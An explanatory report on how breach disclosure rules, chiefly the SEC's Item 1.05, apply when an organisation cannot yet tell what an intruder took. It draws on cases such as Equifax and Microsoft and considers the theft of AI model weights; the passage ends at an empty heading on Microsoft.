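# Breach disclosure rules that force decisions before the scope of a compromise is known

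## What a disclosure rule asks of an organisation that lacks the facts

A breach disclosure rule is a law or regulation that requires an organisation to tell outsiders about an intrusion into its computer systems. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule on cyber incidents serves investors, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) serves people whose personal data an organisation holds, and the US health privacy law HIPAA serves patients. Some recent AI laws mention the files that make up an AI model.

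Under all of these rules, the duty to report often arises within days of discovery, when the organisation seldom knows the scope of the intrusion, meaning what the intruder reached, copied or changed, and over what period. Investigators may need weeks to establish the scope, and sometimes they never do.

### Why the scope stays unknown

Investigators reconstruct an intrusion mainly from logs, the records that computers and network equipment automatically keep of who signed in, which files they opened and how much data went to which address. The security company Sophos found that logs were missing in nearly 42% of the attacks it studied between January 2022 and mid-2023, and that attackers had disabled or wiped them in 82% of the cases with missing logs (*Cybercriminals Disabled or Wiped Out Logs in 82% of Attacks*, 2023).

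Organisations often lack the facts because the logs they need were never available or have expired. In Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), which covers 661 cases up to October 2025, the most common reason for missing logs was that nobody had them. Cases in which the logs had expired doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls (the devices that filter traffic at the edge of a network) keep records for only seven days by default, or even 24 hours. Missing logs make it harder to tell whether data was stolen. Sophos confirmed data theft in 49.77% of its ransomware cases, and the figure rises to 53.92% when cases of possible but unproven theft are included. Among ransomware victims with some sign of theft, then, about one in thirteen could not determine whether it had happened, mostly because they lacked firewall logs. Most of the organisations in the sample were small. A large technology company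 presumably keeps better records, though it also attracts more skilled intruders.

Encryption can hide a data theft while it is happening. *Data Protection* (2018), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how attackers spent about 76 days in 2017 taking personal information from Equifax, an American credit bureau. They ran about 9,000 database queries and sent the results out in small increments over ordinary encrypted web connections. Equifax had a device for inspecting such traffic, but encrypted data passed through unexamined because a digital certificate the device depended on had expired about ten months before the breach. An administrator noticed the intrusion only after renewing the certificate.

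The attackers had left the logs on the affected systems intact, so Equifax could rerun the attackers' queries on a separate machine and work out whose records they had taken. The investigation still took two months. Forty days after discovering the breach, the company gave its first public estimate of 143 million people affected. The later figure was at least 145.5 million in the United States alone.

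Equifax was lucky to have useful logs, and 76 days is not long for espionage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before discovery was 14 days across the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, but 122 days for espionage. Intruders using a hidden access tool called BRICKSTORM remained for nearly 400 days in systems whose owners typically keep logs for 90 days. The tool leaves few traces because it sits in the memory of network devices that have little storage and cannot run ordinary security software. Google Cloud found that in many of these intrusions, the evidence of the first entry had expired before anyone looked for it.

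The closest precedent for a theft of AI models is the theft of a cryptographic key. In 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, using sign-in tokens it had forged with a Microsoft signing key. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel drawn from government and industry, Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key had got out and assigned a team to each. Nine months later Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and it was still unclear whether the group had taken others. Microsoft learned of the theft only because the group used the key against the US State Department, which was monitoring detailed mailbox logs that it had paid extra for.

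### Model weights, and why a copy leaves no gap

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates that two leading models of that time cost $78 million and nearly $200 million to train. The weights are stored as files, and anyone who copies them can run the model if they also have computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND considers that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

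When someone copies a model's weights, the developer's files are unchanged and the model keeps answering customers, so nothing in daily operation reveals the theft. The copy also cannot be recalled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes this point about weights that developers publish deliberately, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that users can then alter and host such a model where the developer cannot see it. A thief can do the same, and one who runs stolen weights on private machines may never produce the kind of signal that exposed the Microsoft theft.

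Some features of model weights favour the defender. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can isolate weights on guarded servers, whereas the know-how behind them is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. Leading models also take up terabytes, which in RAND's view makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. This advantage shrinks if the thief copies slowly. One terabyte spread evenly over 76 days, the length of the Equifax intrusion, is about 13 gigabytes a day, which could be hard to pick out from the traffic of a company that serves AI models online.

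### The six parts of a disclosure rule

Whatever its purpose, a disclosure rule has to settle six things, and each of them becomes awkward when the scope is unknown.

The *trigger* is the event or state of knowledge that starts the reporting duty. It might be the intrusion itself, its discovery, some degree of certainty about it, or a judgement that it is serious. If the trigger is a judgement, an organisation can delay that judgement by investigating slowly. The *clock* is the time allowed between the trigger and the report. Its length means little without knowing the trigger, because a two-day clock that starts at the end of an investigation can leave more time than a thirty-day clock that starts at the first alert.

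The *reporting threshold* is how likely or how serious a compromise must be before the organisation has to report it. Likelihood and seriousness can vary separately, since a company may be certain of a trivial theft or see a slim chance of a disastrous one. A threshold based only on seriousness is hard to apply to a theft that may not have happened.

When evidence is missing, the *burden of proof* determines whether an organisation must report a breach. Suppose an intruder has wiped the logs. The organisation must report if the rule requires it to do so unless it can show that no data was taken. If the duty arises only once someone has established a theft, it doesn't have to report, so an organisation with poor records is better off than one with good ones.

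The *audience* may be the public, a regulator or the people affected, and each can use the news differently. GAO explains that notifying individuals lets them protect themselves against identity theft. Investors can reconsider what a share is worth. A government agency can warn other likely targets without alerting the intruder. If a theft of weights involves no personal data, there is no obvious group of individuals to notify, and the choice is between telling the public and telling the authorities.

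The last requirement is the *duty to update*. A report written without the facts will have gaps and probably mistakes, so some rules let the organisation file an interim notice that states what it does not yet know, then complete the report later. Without a firm duty to correct the record, a wrong account can stand for months. On 6 September 2023 Microsoft wrote in a blog post that the thieves had most probably found its key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Soon afterwards it realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

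### Two errors and a threshold between them

An organisation that must decide whether to disclose a breach before it knows if anything was stolen can make two mistakes. It can report a theft that never happened, which may drive away customers and investors and, if false alarms are frequent, leads people to ignore such notices. Or it can stay silent about a real theft, and people miss the chance to protect themselves.

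The State Department faced this choice in June 2023. Its alert came from a rule that had given false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal. The department contacted Microsoft within a day of the first anomaly, three days before it established that intruders had entered six of its accounts. Microsoft investigated and identified 21 more victim organisations. If the alarm had been false, the report would have wasted some hours of work.

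Doctors meet the same problem when they must treat or not treat a patient who may or may not be ill, and medicine has a simple formula for it. Let *p* be the probability that the intruder took data, *B* the net benefit of giving notice if that is so, and *C* the net cost of giving notice if it is not. Compared with silence, notice has an expected value of *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*. This is positive, and the organisation should notify, when

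*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's original medical threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the net harm of treating someone without the disease. The two expressions are equal when *C* replaces *H*. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* also applies the idea to telling a patient about an untreatable disease, which is perhaps the nearest medical parallel to announcing a theft that nobody can reverse.

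The threshold is 10% if *B* is 9 and *C* is 1, and 50% if both are 1. At a 20% probability of theft, an organisation with the first set of values gains by giving notice (0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.0), and one with the second set loses (0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6). No law states this formula, and no company could measure *B* and *C* precisely, but it illustrates how the same evidence can justify opposite decisions.

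The two sets of numbers could describe the same incident, because much of the benefit of notice goes to outsiders while the company bears most of the burden. If outsiders receive eight of the nine units of benefit, a company that counts only its own share has a *B* of 1 and waits until a breach is 50% likely, although 10% would be enough if everyone's interests were counted. This difference is a large part of the case for making disclosure compulsory. The threshold also depends on who receives the report. If a false alarm does only a tenth as much harm in a confidential report as in a public one, *C* drops to 0.1 and, with *B* at 1, the threshold falls from 50% to about 9%.

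The formula can mislead where a rule defines a breach by the harm it does. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the medical version counts the same thing twice when the disease is defined by the outcome that treatment should prevent. A company would make the same mistake if it lowered *p* because harm seemed unlikely and then lowered *B* for the same reason.

People's decisions also depend on more than the arithmetic. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave case descriptions to 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, and told them the probability above which treatment was justified. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the arithmetic predicts, but a model that added intuition and anticipated regret fitted their choices better. The survey was small and the patients were hypothetical, but executives who fear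 one of the two errors more than the other may well behave similarly.

### When waiting helps

The formula assumes that no further evidence will arrive. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes how doctors decide when they can also order another test. They do nothing when the probability of disease is low, treat at once when it is high, and investigate further when it is in between. An organisation with a moderate suspicion will also want to investigate further, but delay helps it only if new evidence is likely to arrive and dealing with the harm can wait. *Management of Non-Financial Risks* describes the same trade-off in business planning, where postponing a decision brings better information but can also allow a source of loss to continue.

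Equifax could learn more by waiting because its logs were intact, but Microsoft spent nine months on its hypotheses and still could not explain the theft. Delay can also destroy evidence. If a firewall stores only seven days of records, the organisation loses another day of them each day it fails to make a copy. Harm may soon follow a theft. Sophos found that in nearly half of the ransomware cases with confirmed exfiltration, the data appeared in public within 19.5 days. Publication confirms the theft, but by then the damage is under way, and spies have no reason to publish what they steal.

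An investigation also shows less when the logs are thin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company puts the chance of theft at 30%, searches its logs and finds nothing. If the logs would reveal a theft nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 4%. If they would reveal one only one time in ten, it falls to about 28%. Either way, the company can truthfully announce that it has found no evidence of theft. But if the threshold for giving notice is a 10% chance of theft, the company may stay silent in the first case and should give notice in the second, and spending more weeks on the same logs will not change that.

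An AI company that suspects its weights were stolen could easily face a reporting deadline with only sparse logs and no better evidence to come. Its obligations while facts are missing depend on each law's trigger, deadline, reporting threshold and burden of proof, and on whom it must tell and when it must update its report.

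## The SEC rule: four business days after judging an incident material

Public companies in the United States use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Item 1.05 of the form covers material cybersecurity incidents. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, adopted this item on 26 July 2023 by three votes to two, as Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* (2023) reports. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. Neither discovering the incident nor finding proof that an intruder took data starts the four days.

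Guidance from 2011 and 2018 had told companies that existing rules could already require them to disclose cyber incidents. The SEC (2023) adopted the new rule because it believed companies still disclosed too little, and that their disclosures varied in location and detail. Most companies had to comply with Item 1.05 from 18 December 2023, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies*, and smaller ones had another 180 days. The rule does not apply to private companies that do not report to the SEC. Foreign companies with US-listed shares generally have a lighter duty, which is to report on Form 6-K what they have already disclosed abroad, to a stock exchange or to their investors.

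### What counts as an incident

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as any unauthorised event, or series of related ones, on or through a company's information systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or the information in them. A suspected theft can therefore be an incident without proof that files were copied, because an intruder who reaches a server full of trade secrets has already put the secrets' confidentiality at risk.

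Many of the companies and trade groups that commented on the 2022 draft asked the SEC to replace "jeopardizes" with a narrower verb, such as "adversely affects". The SEC kept "jeopardizes", reasoning that the definition by itself requires nobody to file, because Item 1.05 applies only to material incidents, and those will usually involve actual harm. But the harm may come later. A company whose intellectual property has been stolen may lose nothing at first but foresee damage as the thieves sell it on. The SEC also allowed for uncommon cases in which the jeopardy alone materially affects the company before any harm occurs.

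The definition is broad in other ways. It covers accidents, such as leaving a database of customer records open to the internet. It also covers systems the company uses but does not own, such as computers rented from a cloud provider, although the company need not question the provider beyond their usual channels. A "series" of related occurrences counts as one incident, so a company cannot divide a long intrusion into pieces that are each too small to report. The SEC gives the example of an attacker who makes many small but continuous attacks on the same company.

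### Materiality when nobody can prove a theft

The SEC declined to write a special test of materiality for cyber incidents and pointed to US Supreme Court decisions. *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) concerned what a company had to tell its shareholders before a vote. The Court held that a fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important or, as the Court also put it, that it would significantly alter the "total mix" of available information. A lower court had asked only whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. The Supreme Court thought that test too loose because companies afraid of being sued would overwhelm shareholders with trivial information.

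*TSC* does not explain how to judge the materiality of something that may not be true. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) comes closer, because it deals with events that may not happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. It argued that the talks were immaterial until the two sides had agreed on the price and structure of a deal. The Court rejected that argument and held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on weighing its probability against its magnitude for the company.

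Suppose a company worth $50 billion would lose $10 billion if a competitor obtained its main trade secrets. If there is a 20% chance that an intruder took them, the expected loss is $2 billion, or 4% of the company's value, and many investors would want to know. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is $100 million, or 0.2%. The Court set no threshold above which the expected loss becomes material. Investors may also care more about a small chance of ruin than the expected loss suggests.

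A suspected breach isn't quite like a merger, because a merger lies in the future, while a theft has either happened or not and the company doesn't know which. This makes little difference to an investor trying to price the shares. *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), which the SEC also cites, is relevant because it dealt with weak evidence about something that might already be true. Matrixx sold a cold remedy and had received reports of users losing their sense of smell. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but the Court held that they could still be material.

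Some commenters asked the SEC to let companies wait until they had verified the underlying information to "a high degree of confidence" and it was unlikely to change. The SEC did not adopt this proposal, which would have let most companies with missing logs delay disclosure. It also rejected numerical triggers, such as a percentage of revenue. A theft of information can be material because it harms customers or others, even if the sums involved are small, and damage to a company's reputation is hard to measure in money.

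The SEC repeats the advice in *TSC* to resolve doubts about a fact's importance in favour of investors. This encourages disclosure, but the company still decides. A company that concludes from limited evidence that an incident is immaterial files nothing under Item 1.05, and it does not first have to prove that its data is safe.

### How long the company may take to decide

To stop companies from delaying the disclosure deadline by putting off their judgement, an instruction to Item 1.05 requires them to judge materiality "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". The draft had required a judgement "as soon as reasonably practicable", but commenters objected that this would push companies into conclusions before they had enough information. The SEC agreed and changed the wording.

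The release gives examples of unreasonable delay. A board committee that decides on materiality may not put off its meeting beyond the time it normally needs to convene. A company may not extend its internal deadlines for assessing an incident, or change the criteria for telling senior managers about one, to postpone the decision. Following its normal procedures will count as evidence of good faith.

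The SEC considers that a company may know enough to judge an incident material before it knows everything about it, if the incident affects what the company considers its "crown jewels" (an AI company's model weights would presumably qualify) or if an intruder has accessed or copied large quantities of particularly important data. A company cannot delay its judgement just because it is unable to determine the incident's full extent, even if the cause is "the nature of the incident or the company's systems". Poor logs are therefore not a valid reason for delay.

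How the rule applies is less clear when a company does not know whether the intruder touched anything valuable. In the SEC's examples, the company knows that key systems or important data are involved, but not to what extent. A company that knows only that someone was in its network has weaker grounds for calling the incident material and a better case for investigating further. The rule also sets no maximum time between discovering an incident and judging whether it is material.

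Suppose a company discovers an intrusion on Monday 2 November 2026, investigates for five weeks, and judges it material on Monday 7 December. It must file by Friday 11 December. If it files that day, investors learn of the intrusion 39 days after the company did, and the filing is on time if five weeks was a reasonable time to investigate. If the company instead judges the intrusion material on Thursday 10 December, the deadline is Wednesday 16 December, because weekends do not count.

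During those weeks the company may warn other businesses and the government. The SEC does not treat such a warning as a judgement that the incident is material, so it does not start the four-business-day period. The company's directors and executives may not trade its shares while they hold material information that the public lacks.

The SEC also limited some of the consequences of filing late, because companies have to make this judgement quickly. A company that files an Item 1.05 report late does not lose the right to use Form S-3, a short form for selling new securities. Failing to file does not by itself count as fraud under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main antifraud rule, but a company that files and knowingly misdescribes the incident can still face a fraud claim. The SEC can also take action over the missed report.

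### What the filing contains and when it needs an amendment

An Item 1.05 filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing. It must also describe the material impact on the company, actual or reasonably likely, including on its finances and operating results. Impact includes harm to the company's reputation, competitiveness, or relations with customers and suppliers, and may include the prospect of lawsuits or regulatory action.

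The draft rule would have required every company to state whether anyone had stolen, altered or accessed data, whether the incident was still going on, and whether the company had fixed the problem. The SEC removed these items after commenters warned that the details could help attackers. A company now has to discuss data theft only if the theft is a material part of the incident or its impact, so investors cannot assume that no data was stolen because a filing doesn't mention theft. The company may also leave out technical details about its systems, weaknesses and planned response if disclosing them would hinder that response.

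A company that lacks some of the required information must still file on time. It states in the filing that the information is undetermined or unavailable, then supplies it in an amended Form 8-K. The amendment is due within four business days after the company determines the information or the information becomes available. The company must determine any undetermined information without unreasonable delay.

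The company in the earlier example could file on 11 December and write that it does not yet know the scope. If its investigators then establish on Wednesday 20 January 2027 that the intruder copied its most valuable files, the company must amend the filing by Tuesday 26 January. If they never establish what the intruder took, the company never has to file an amendment on that point. Item 1.05 does not require a final report, so the first filing can be the only one, even if it leaves the main question open.

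The company must amend its first filing only to add required information that was missing from it. But the SEC reminds companies that other parts of securities law may require them to correct a statement that was untrue when they made it, or to update one that has become materially inaccurate while investors still rely on it. If Microsoft had put its mistaken account of the stolen signing key into a securities filing, and the mistake had been material, leaving it uncorrected for months would have been legally risky.

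### Delay for national security or public safety

Item 1.05 lets a company delay its filing if the US Attorney General finds that making the incident public would create a substantial risk to public safety or national security, and tells the SEC so in writing. The risk has to come from the disclosure itself, so a theft that is serious for national security does not qualify if announcing it would do no further damage. The only other exception to the deadline is a short allowance for telephone companies that are subject to a separate federal rule.

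The delay comes in stages, and each stage needs its own determination. The last column shows how long a company could delay a filing due on 11 December 2026.

| Stage | Maximum length | Grounds | Delay ends by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First delay | 30 days | National security or public safety | 10 January 2027 |
| Extension | 30 more days | National security or public safety | 9 February 2027 |
| Final extension, in extraordinary circumstances | 60 more days | National security only | 10 April 2027 |
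| Anything longer | Set by the SEC | The Attorney General indicates that more delay is necessary, and the SEC agrees to an exemption | No fixed date |

Many commenters wanted a much wider exception that would allow a delay whenever the police were investigating. Some proposed letting a company file confidentially at first and publish the report when the investigation ended. The SEC kept to the narrower grounds. Other agencies can ask the Attorney General to act, but the SEC wanted to deal with a single department to keep the system workable.

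A company has little time to obtain a delay. According to *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) and four banking associations, the company must contact the FBI or another federal agency promptly after judging the incident material, and provide detailed information about it. Officials then have to assess the request within the same four business days. The associations complain that the company and the officials are still working out what happened, and that a government shutdown could slow the process further. A company that doesn't know what the intruder took will also struggle to explain why announcing the incident would be dangerous.

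### Item 8.01 for incidents that a company has not judged material

After the rule took effect, some companies, including Microsoft, filed under Item 1.05 before they had decided whether an incident was material. Others used it while stating that they expected no material impact. On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC division that reviews company filings, published a statement asking companies to keep Item 1.05 for incidents they had judged material. Gerding wrote that using it for other incidents could confuse investors.

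Gerding encouraged companies that wanted to announce an incident before judging it material, or after judging it immaterial, to use a different part of the form, such as Item 8.01 ("Other Events"). That item is for news a company chooses to publish, and it has no comparable deadline. If the company later judges the incident material, it must file again under Item 1.05 within four business days of that judgement. Gerding also said that if an incident is so significant that the company considers it material before it can estimate the impact, the company should file under Item 1.05 from the start, state that the impact is undetermined, and amend the filing later.

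The statement is staff guidance and did not change the text of the rule. It gave a company with an unconfirmed suspicion a way to tell the public early without committing itself on materiality. A company that files under Item 8.01 must still judge materiality without unreasonable delay, but a slow judgement may be less noticeable because the company has already disclosed something. Investors also can't tell from the heading alone whether the company has found the incident immaterial or has yet to decide.

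Companies changed how they file after the statement. SIFMA counts about 50 cyber-related filings under Item 8.01 since then, and reports that filings under Item 1.05 fell by more than half in 2025 compared with the year before. It argues that Item 1.05 is unnecessary because companies are managing well with the older, voluntary item. But one would also expect these figures if companies were simply following Gerding's advice, and they don't show how many companies would have announced anything if no filing had been mandatory.

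### The case for repeal, and the replies to it

Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, voted against the rule in 2023. Peirce argued that it would help hackers more than investors. Uyeda objected to creating duties for cybersecurity "that do not exist for any other topic". On 22 May 2025, the five trade associations that later wrote the SIFMA letter petitioned the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies. The SEC has posted their petition as the *Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. They repeated the request in the letter, dated 10 April 2026. They and others had made many of the same arguments about the draft in 2022, so the SEC had already answered most of them in its release.

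The associations object that a public filing during an incident alerts the intruder before the government can assess the threat and circulate technical warning signs to other likely victims. It may also attract other criminals to a company whose defences are already under strain. The SEC replied that it had removed the details most useful to attackers, and that some companies already disclosed ongoing incidents. It accepted that news of an incident might still tip off an intruder, but considered this risk justified by investors' need for timely information.

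Neither side measured the risk, which surely varies. A ransomware gang that has sent its demand knows the victim is aware of the intrusion. A spy may not know this, so investigators who are quietly watching one to learn the scope of an intrusion have more to lose from publicity. The national security exception would cover some of these cases if the Attorney General acts in time.

The associations also see a conflict with confidential reporting. They count at least ten federal requirements under which financial institutions report cyber incidents in confidence, and they point out that Congress made reports under a 2022 law on critical infrastructure confidential so that companies would be frank. In their view, requiring a public filing within four business days after a company judges an incident material undermines that choice. The SEC answered that confidential reports help the government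 respond to an attack but don't inform shareholders. After reviewing the laws that commenters had named, the SEC found only one direct conflict, with the rule for telephone companies, and wrote an exception for it.

The associations also argue that Item 1.05 harms investors. They say it makes companies "lock in" public statements while the facts are incomplete and changing, so investors receive premature and possibly misleading reports. They cite companies that filed before finishing their materiality analysis, but the rule does not require this, because the four days begin only when the analysis is complete. They argue more convincingly that companies file early because they fear the SEC will second-guess them later. A vague standard such as "without unreasonable delay" could well have that effect, although the recent fall in Item 1.05 filings suggests that the fear has eased or that companies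 now deal with it by filing under Item 8.01.

The SEC acknowledged in 2023 that an incident might look material at first and turn out not to be. It expected this to happen occasionally, and thought that waiting longer to disclose would cause shares to be mispriced far more often. It also cited evidence that attackers, employees and others can profit by trading before a breach becomes public.

The California public pension fund CalPERS, the Council of Institutional Investors and the advocacy group Better Markets also supported the draft of Item 1.05 and considered existing disclosures inadequate for investment decisions. Better Markets expected that a shorter gap between discovery and disclosure would reduce insider trading. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee supported the requirement too, and suggested that companies explain the main factors behind their materiality judgement. The SEC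 did not make that a separate requirement.

The associations' remaining complaints are about extortion and liability. According to SIFMA, criminals have threatened to report victims to the SEC unless they pay a ransom, and insurers and shareholders' lawyers can use an early filing against the company. The threat to report works best against a company that has failed to disclose a material incident, though a company that has complied with the rule may also pay to avoid a dispute. The SEC had refused to put Item 1.05 reports in a category with less legal liability, because it wanted them to be accurate. The associations ask the SEC, if it keeps the rule, to confirm that securities law's protection for forward-looking statements covers companies' predictions about an incident's scope and impact. This would help most when a company is unsure what happened, and companies would still have to disclose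 material incidents.

The two sides differ most on what would happen without Item 1.05. The associations expect companies to disclose material incidents under Item 8.01 and in their regular reports, as they did before 2023. The SEC wrote the rule because it believed companies had not been doing so reliably. US securities law does not generally require companies to disclose every material fact immediately. The Supreme Court noted in *Basic* that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 unless the company has a duty to speak. If Item 1.05 were repealed, a company with a serious but unproven suspicion could often wait for its next regular report without breaking any SEC rule.

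### Whether the rule stands in December 2026

Item 1.05 remains in force. The SEC would normally have to publish a proposal and take comments before repealing it, and the disclosure reforms it proposed in 2026, up to mid-November, concern other subjects. The spring proposals would let companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly, simplify the categories of company, make it easier to sell new securities, and repeal the climate disclosure rules, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates Capital Markets Edition* (2026). In September the SEC proposed changes to shareholder votes, described in WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). The proposal of 13 November deals with executive pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

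A wider reform could still affect Item 1.05. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, in *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited comments on the agency's main body of disclosure requirements, aiming to limit them to material information. The SIFMA letter was one response. Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions* reports that the SEC's regulatory agenda of 7 July planned a proposal for the autumn. Some respondents want a general clause letting companies omit immaterial information even where a specific item asks for it, but this would change little for Item 1.05, which already covers only material incidents.

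A change to the definition of an incident would matter more. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K takes its definition from Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which governs cybersecurity disclosures in annual reports. SIFMA and its co-signatories want the SEC to repeal Item 106 as well or, failing that, to replace the definition with one that bank regulators use. That definition requires "actual harm" and a material disruption of the business that has occurred or is reasonably likely to. If the SEC applied it to Item 1.05, a suspected theft would not count until someone had established harm. Even a proven theft might not count if the intruder only copied files and the business kept running.

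The spring proposals would also weaken some of the protections that the associations cite in arguing for repeal. One is the disclosure of risk factors in companies' regular reports, where the associations say investors would still learn about cyber risks. Under the proposal on categories of company, about 80.8% of public companies could leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports, according to Maynard Nexsen's *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting* (2026). A newly listed company of any size would have that option for at least five years. If the SEC adopted both this proposal and half-yearly reporting, and also repealed Item 1.05, such a company could discover a material breach just after one regular report and have no fixed date for telling investors until the next, about six months later.

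## How companies have filed under the SEC rule before knowing the scope

Since December 2023, companies have disclosed intrusions under Item 1.05, often while still investigating them. Their filings show how they word a report when they lack the facts, and the SEC's letters and lawsuits show which wording the agency objects to.

### How many companies have filed, and what they left open

By 15 June 2026, companies had filed 71 reports under Item 1.05, of which 49 were first reports and 22 were amendments, according to edgar.tools' *SEC Cyber Incidents*, a commercial database that collects them from the SEC's public archive. The amendments came from 19 companies. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings, describes how River Financial, a bank holding company, filed on 25 June 2026 and amended its report three times in the next five weeks.

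Filings under Item 8.01 are harder to count because companies use that item for many kinds of news, but the law firm Debevoise tracks both items. Its *Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that 17 companies used Item 1.05 before Gerding's statement of 21 May 2024, which steered undecided companies towards Item 8.01, and that nine did so in the rest of that year. The number of companies using Item 8.01 rose from six in the months of 2024 before the statement to 28 in the months after it.

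*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure (Item 1.05 8-K)*, a guide from the legal software company Vaquill, gives a newer Debevoise count, dated 21 May 2026, of 29 companies under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, including five that used both. Vaquill treats these as totals since the rule began, but they cannot be, because Debevoise had already counted 26 companies under Item 1.05 by February 2025 and edgar.tools lists 20 more after that. The figures would make sense if the count started with Gerding's statement, because edgar.tools lists exactly 29 companies making a first report under Item 1.05 in the two years after it.

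Companies now often use Item 8.01 for incidents they do not yet understand. Stryker, a medical device maker, did so on 11 March 2026, writing that it had not yet determined whether a material impact was likely. On 9 April, according to edgar.tools, it filed an amended report under Item 1.05. *List all cybersecurity incidents in a date range* records that the Coca-Cola Company used Item 8.01 on 16 July, when ransomware had stopped US production at its dairy subsidiary fairlife and the company had not determined whether the incident was material. Counting only Item 1.05 filings therefore misses many companies that are still unsure.

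Even under Item 1.05, nine of the first 11 companies to file identified no material impact (Debevoise, 2024). Of the 26 companies in Debevoise's later count, seven identified a material impact in their first filing and two more did so in an amendment. The other 17 include companies that expected no material impact and companies that had not yet decided, but Debevoise does not separate the two groups.

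Companies were also slow to establish which data intruders had reached. Twenty of the 26 reported that someone had accessed or taken data. Six described the data in their first filing, and nine did so only in an amendment. One company first blamed a foreign state, then corrected this to a criminal group.

These gaps result partly from speed. The median time from detecting an incident to filing was 4.5 business days, and nearly half the companies filed within four. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) likewise describes companies that report quickly and give the bare minimum of detail.

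Outsiders can rarely check whether a company met its deadline. According to edgar.tools, only 12 of the 71 filings give the date of the materiality decision, and nine of those 12 were filed on time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig looked at filings since April 2024 and found that companies amending a filing do not state when they learned the new information, so outsiders also cannot tell whether they amended within four business days (*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, 2025).

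### How the SEC's staff responded to "not yet determined"

The SEC's staff wrote to some of the companies about these filings. V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, had reported in December 2023 that it did not yet know the full scope, nature or impact of its incident. On 5 January 2024 the staff asked it to describe the affected operations and all material impacts, including damage to its reputation and its relations with suppliers. V.F. amended its report on 18 January, adding detail about the scope but no further material impact.

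AT&T, by contrast, knew what the hackers had taken. In July 2024 it reported that they had stolen call and text records of nearly all its customers, and that it had not yet determined whether a material financial impact was likely. SEC staff asked why it had used Item 1.05. AT&T said an incident can be material even if it has no material impact to disclose, and the staff disagreed.

The staff's position is awkward for a company that only suspects a theft. Under the *Basic* test, a 10% chance of a ruinous loss may well be material already, but few people would call such a loss "reasonably likely". The company could therefore have a material incident but no impact that meets the wording of Item 1.05. It could follow Gerding's advice and file with the impact marked as undetermined, but judging by the AT&T letters, the staff may then ask why it used that item.

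### What happened to share prices

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 Item 1.05 filings by 36 companies up to 12 November 2025. Block compared each company's closing share price on the trading day before the filing with its price five trading days after it. Prices fell by an average of 3.07%. If such filings had no effect on average, a fall at least this large would appear in about 1% of samples (*p* = 0.0098).

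The fall came almost entirely from small companies. Those worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49% on average, while larger ones gained 0.43%. Technology companies did no worse than others.

The study has some weaknesses. Block did not subtract overall market movement, and counted each filing as a separate incident, so UnitedHealth's three reports on one attack count three times. Block also sorted companies by their current market value instead of their value before the breach. A company could therefore count as small because its shares collapsed after filing, which would exaggerate the difference between small and large companies.

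The median share price move in edgar.tools' data is −2.4%, and shares fell after 41 of the 61 filings. The median is less sensitive than the mean to extreme cases, and the data has several. Shares of the car-sharing company Zoomcar fell 55.6% in the five trading days after its filing, and those of Bitcoin Depot rose 75.5%.

None of this measures the cost of disclosing before a company has the facts. The prices reflect the bad news itself, much of which would have come out anyway. All these companies had also suffered a real incident, so the figures are of little use for estimating *C* in the threshold formula, the cost of announcing a theft that turns out never to have happened. Measuring the cost of early disclosure would require comparing similar breaches that companies announced at different stages of their investigations.

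### Microsoft, January to March 2024

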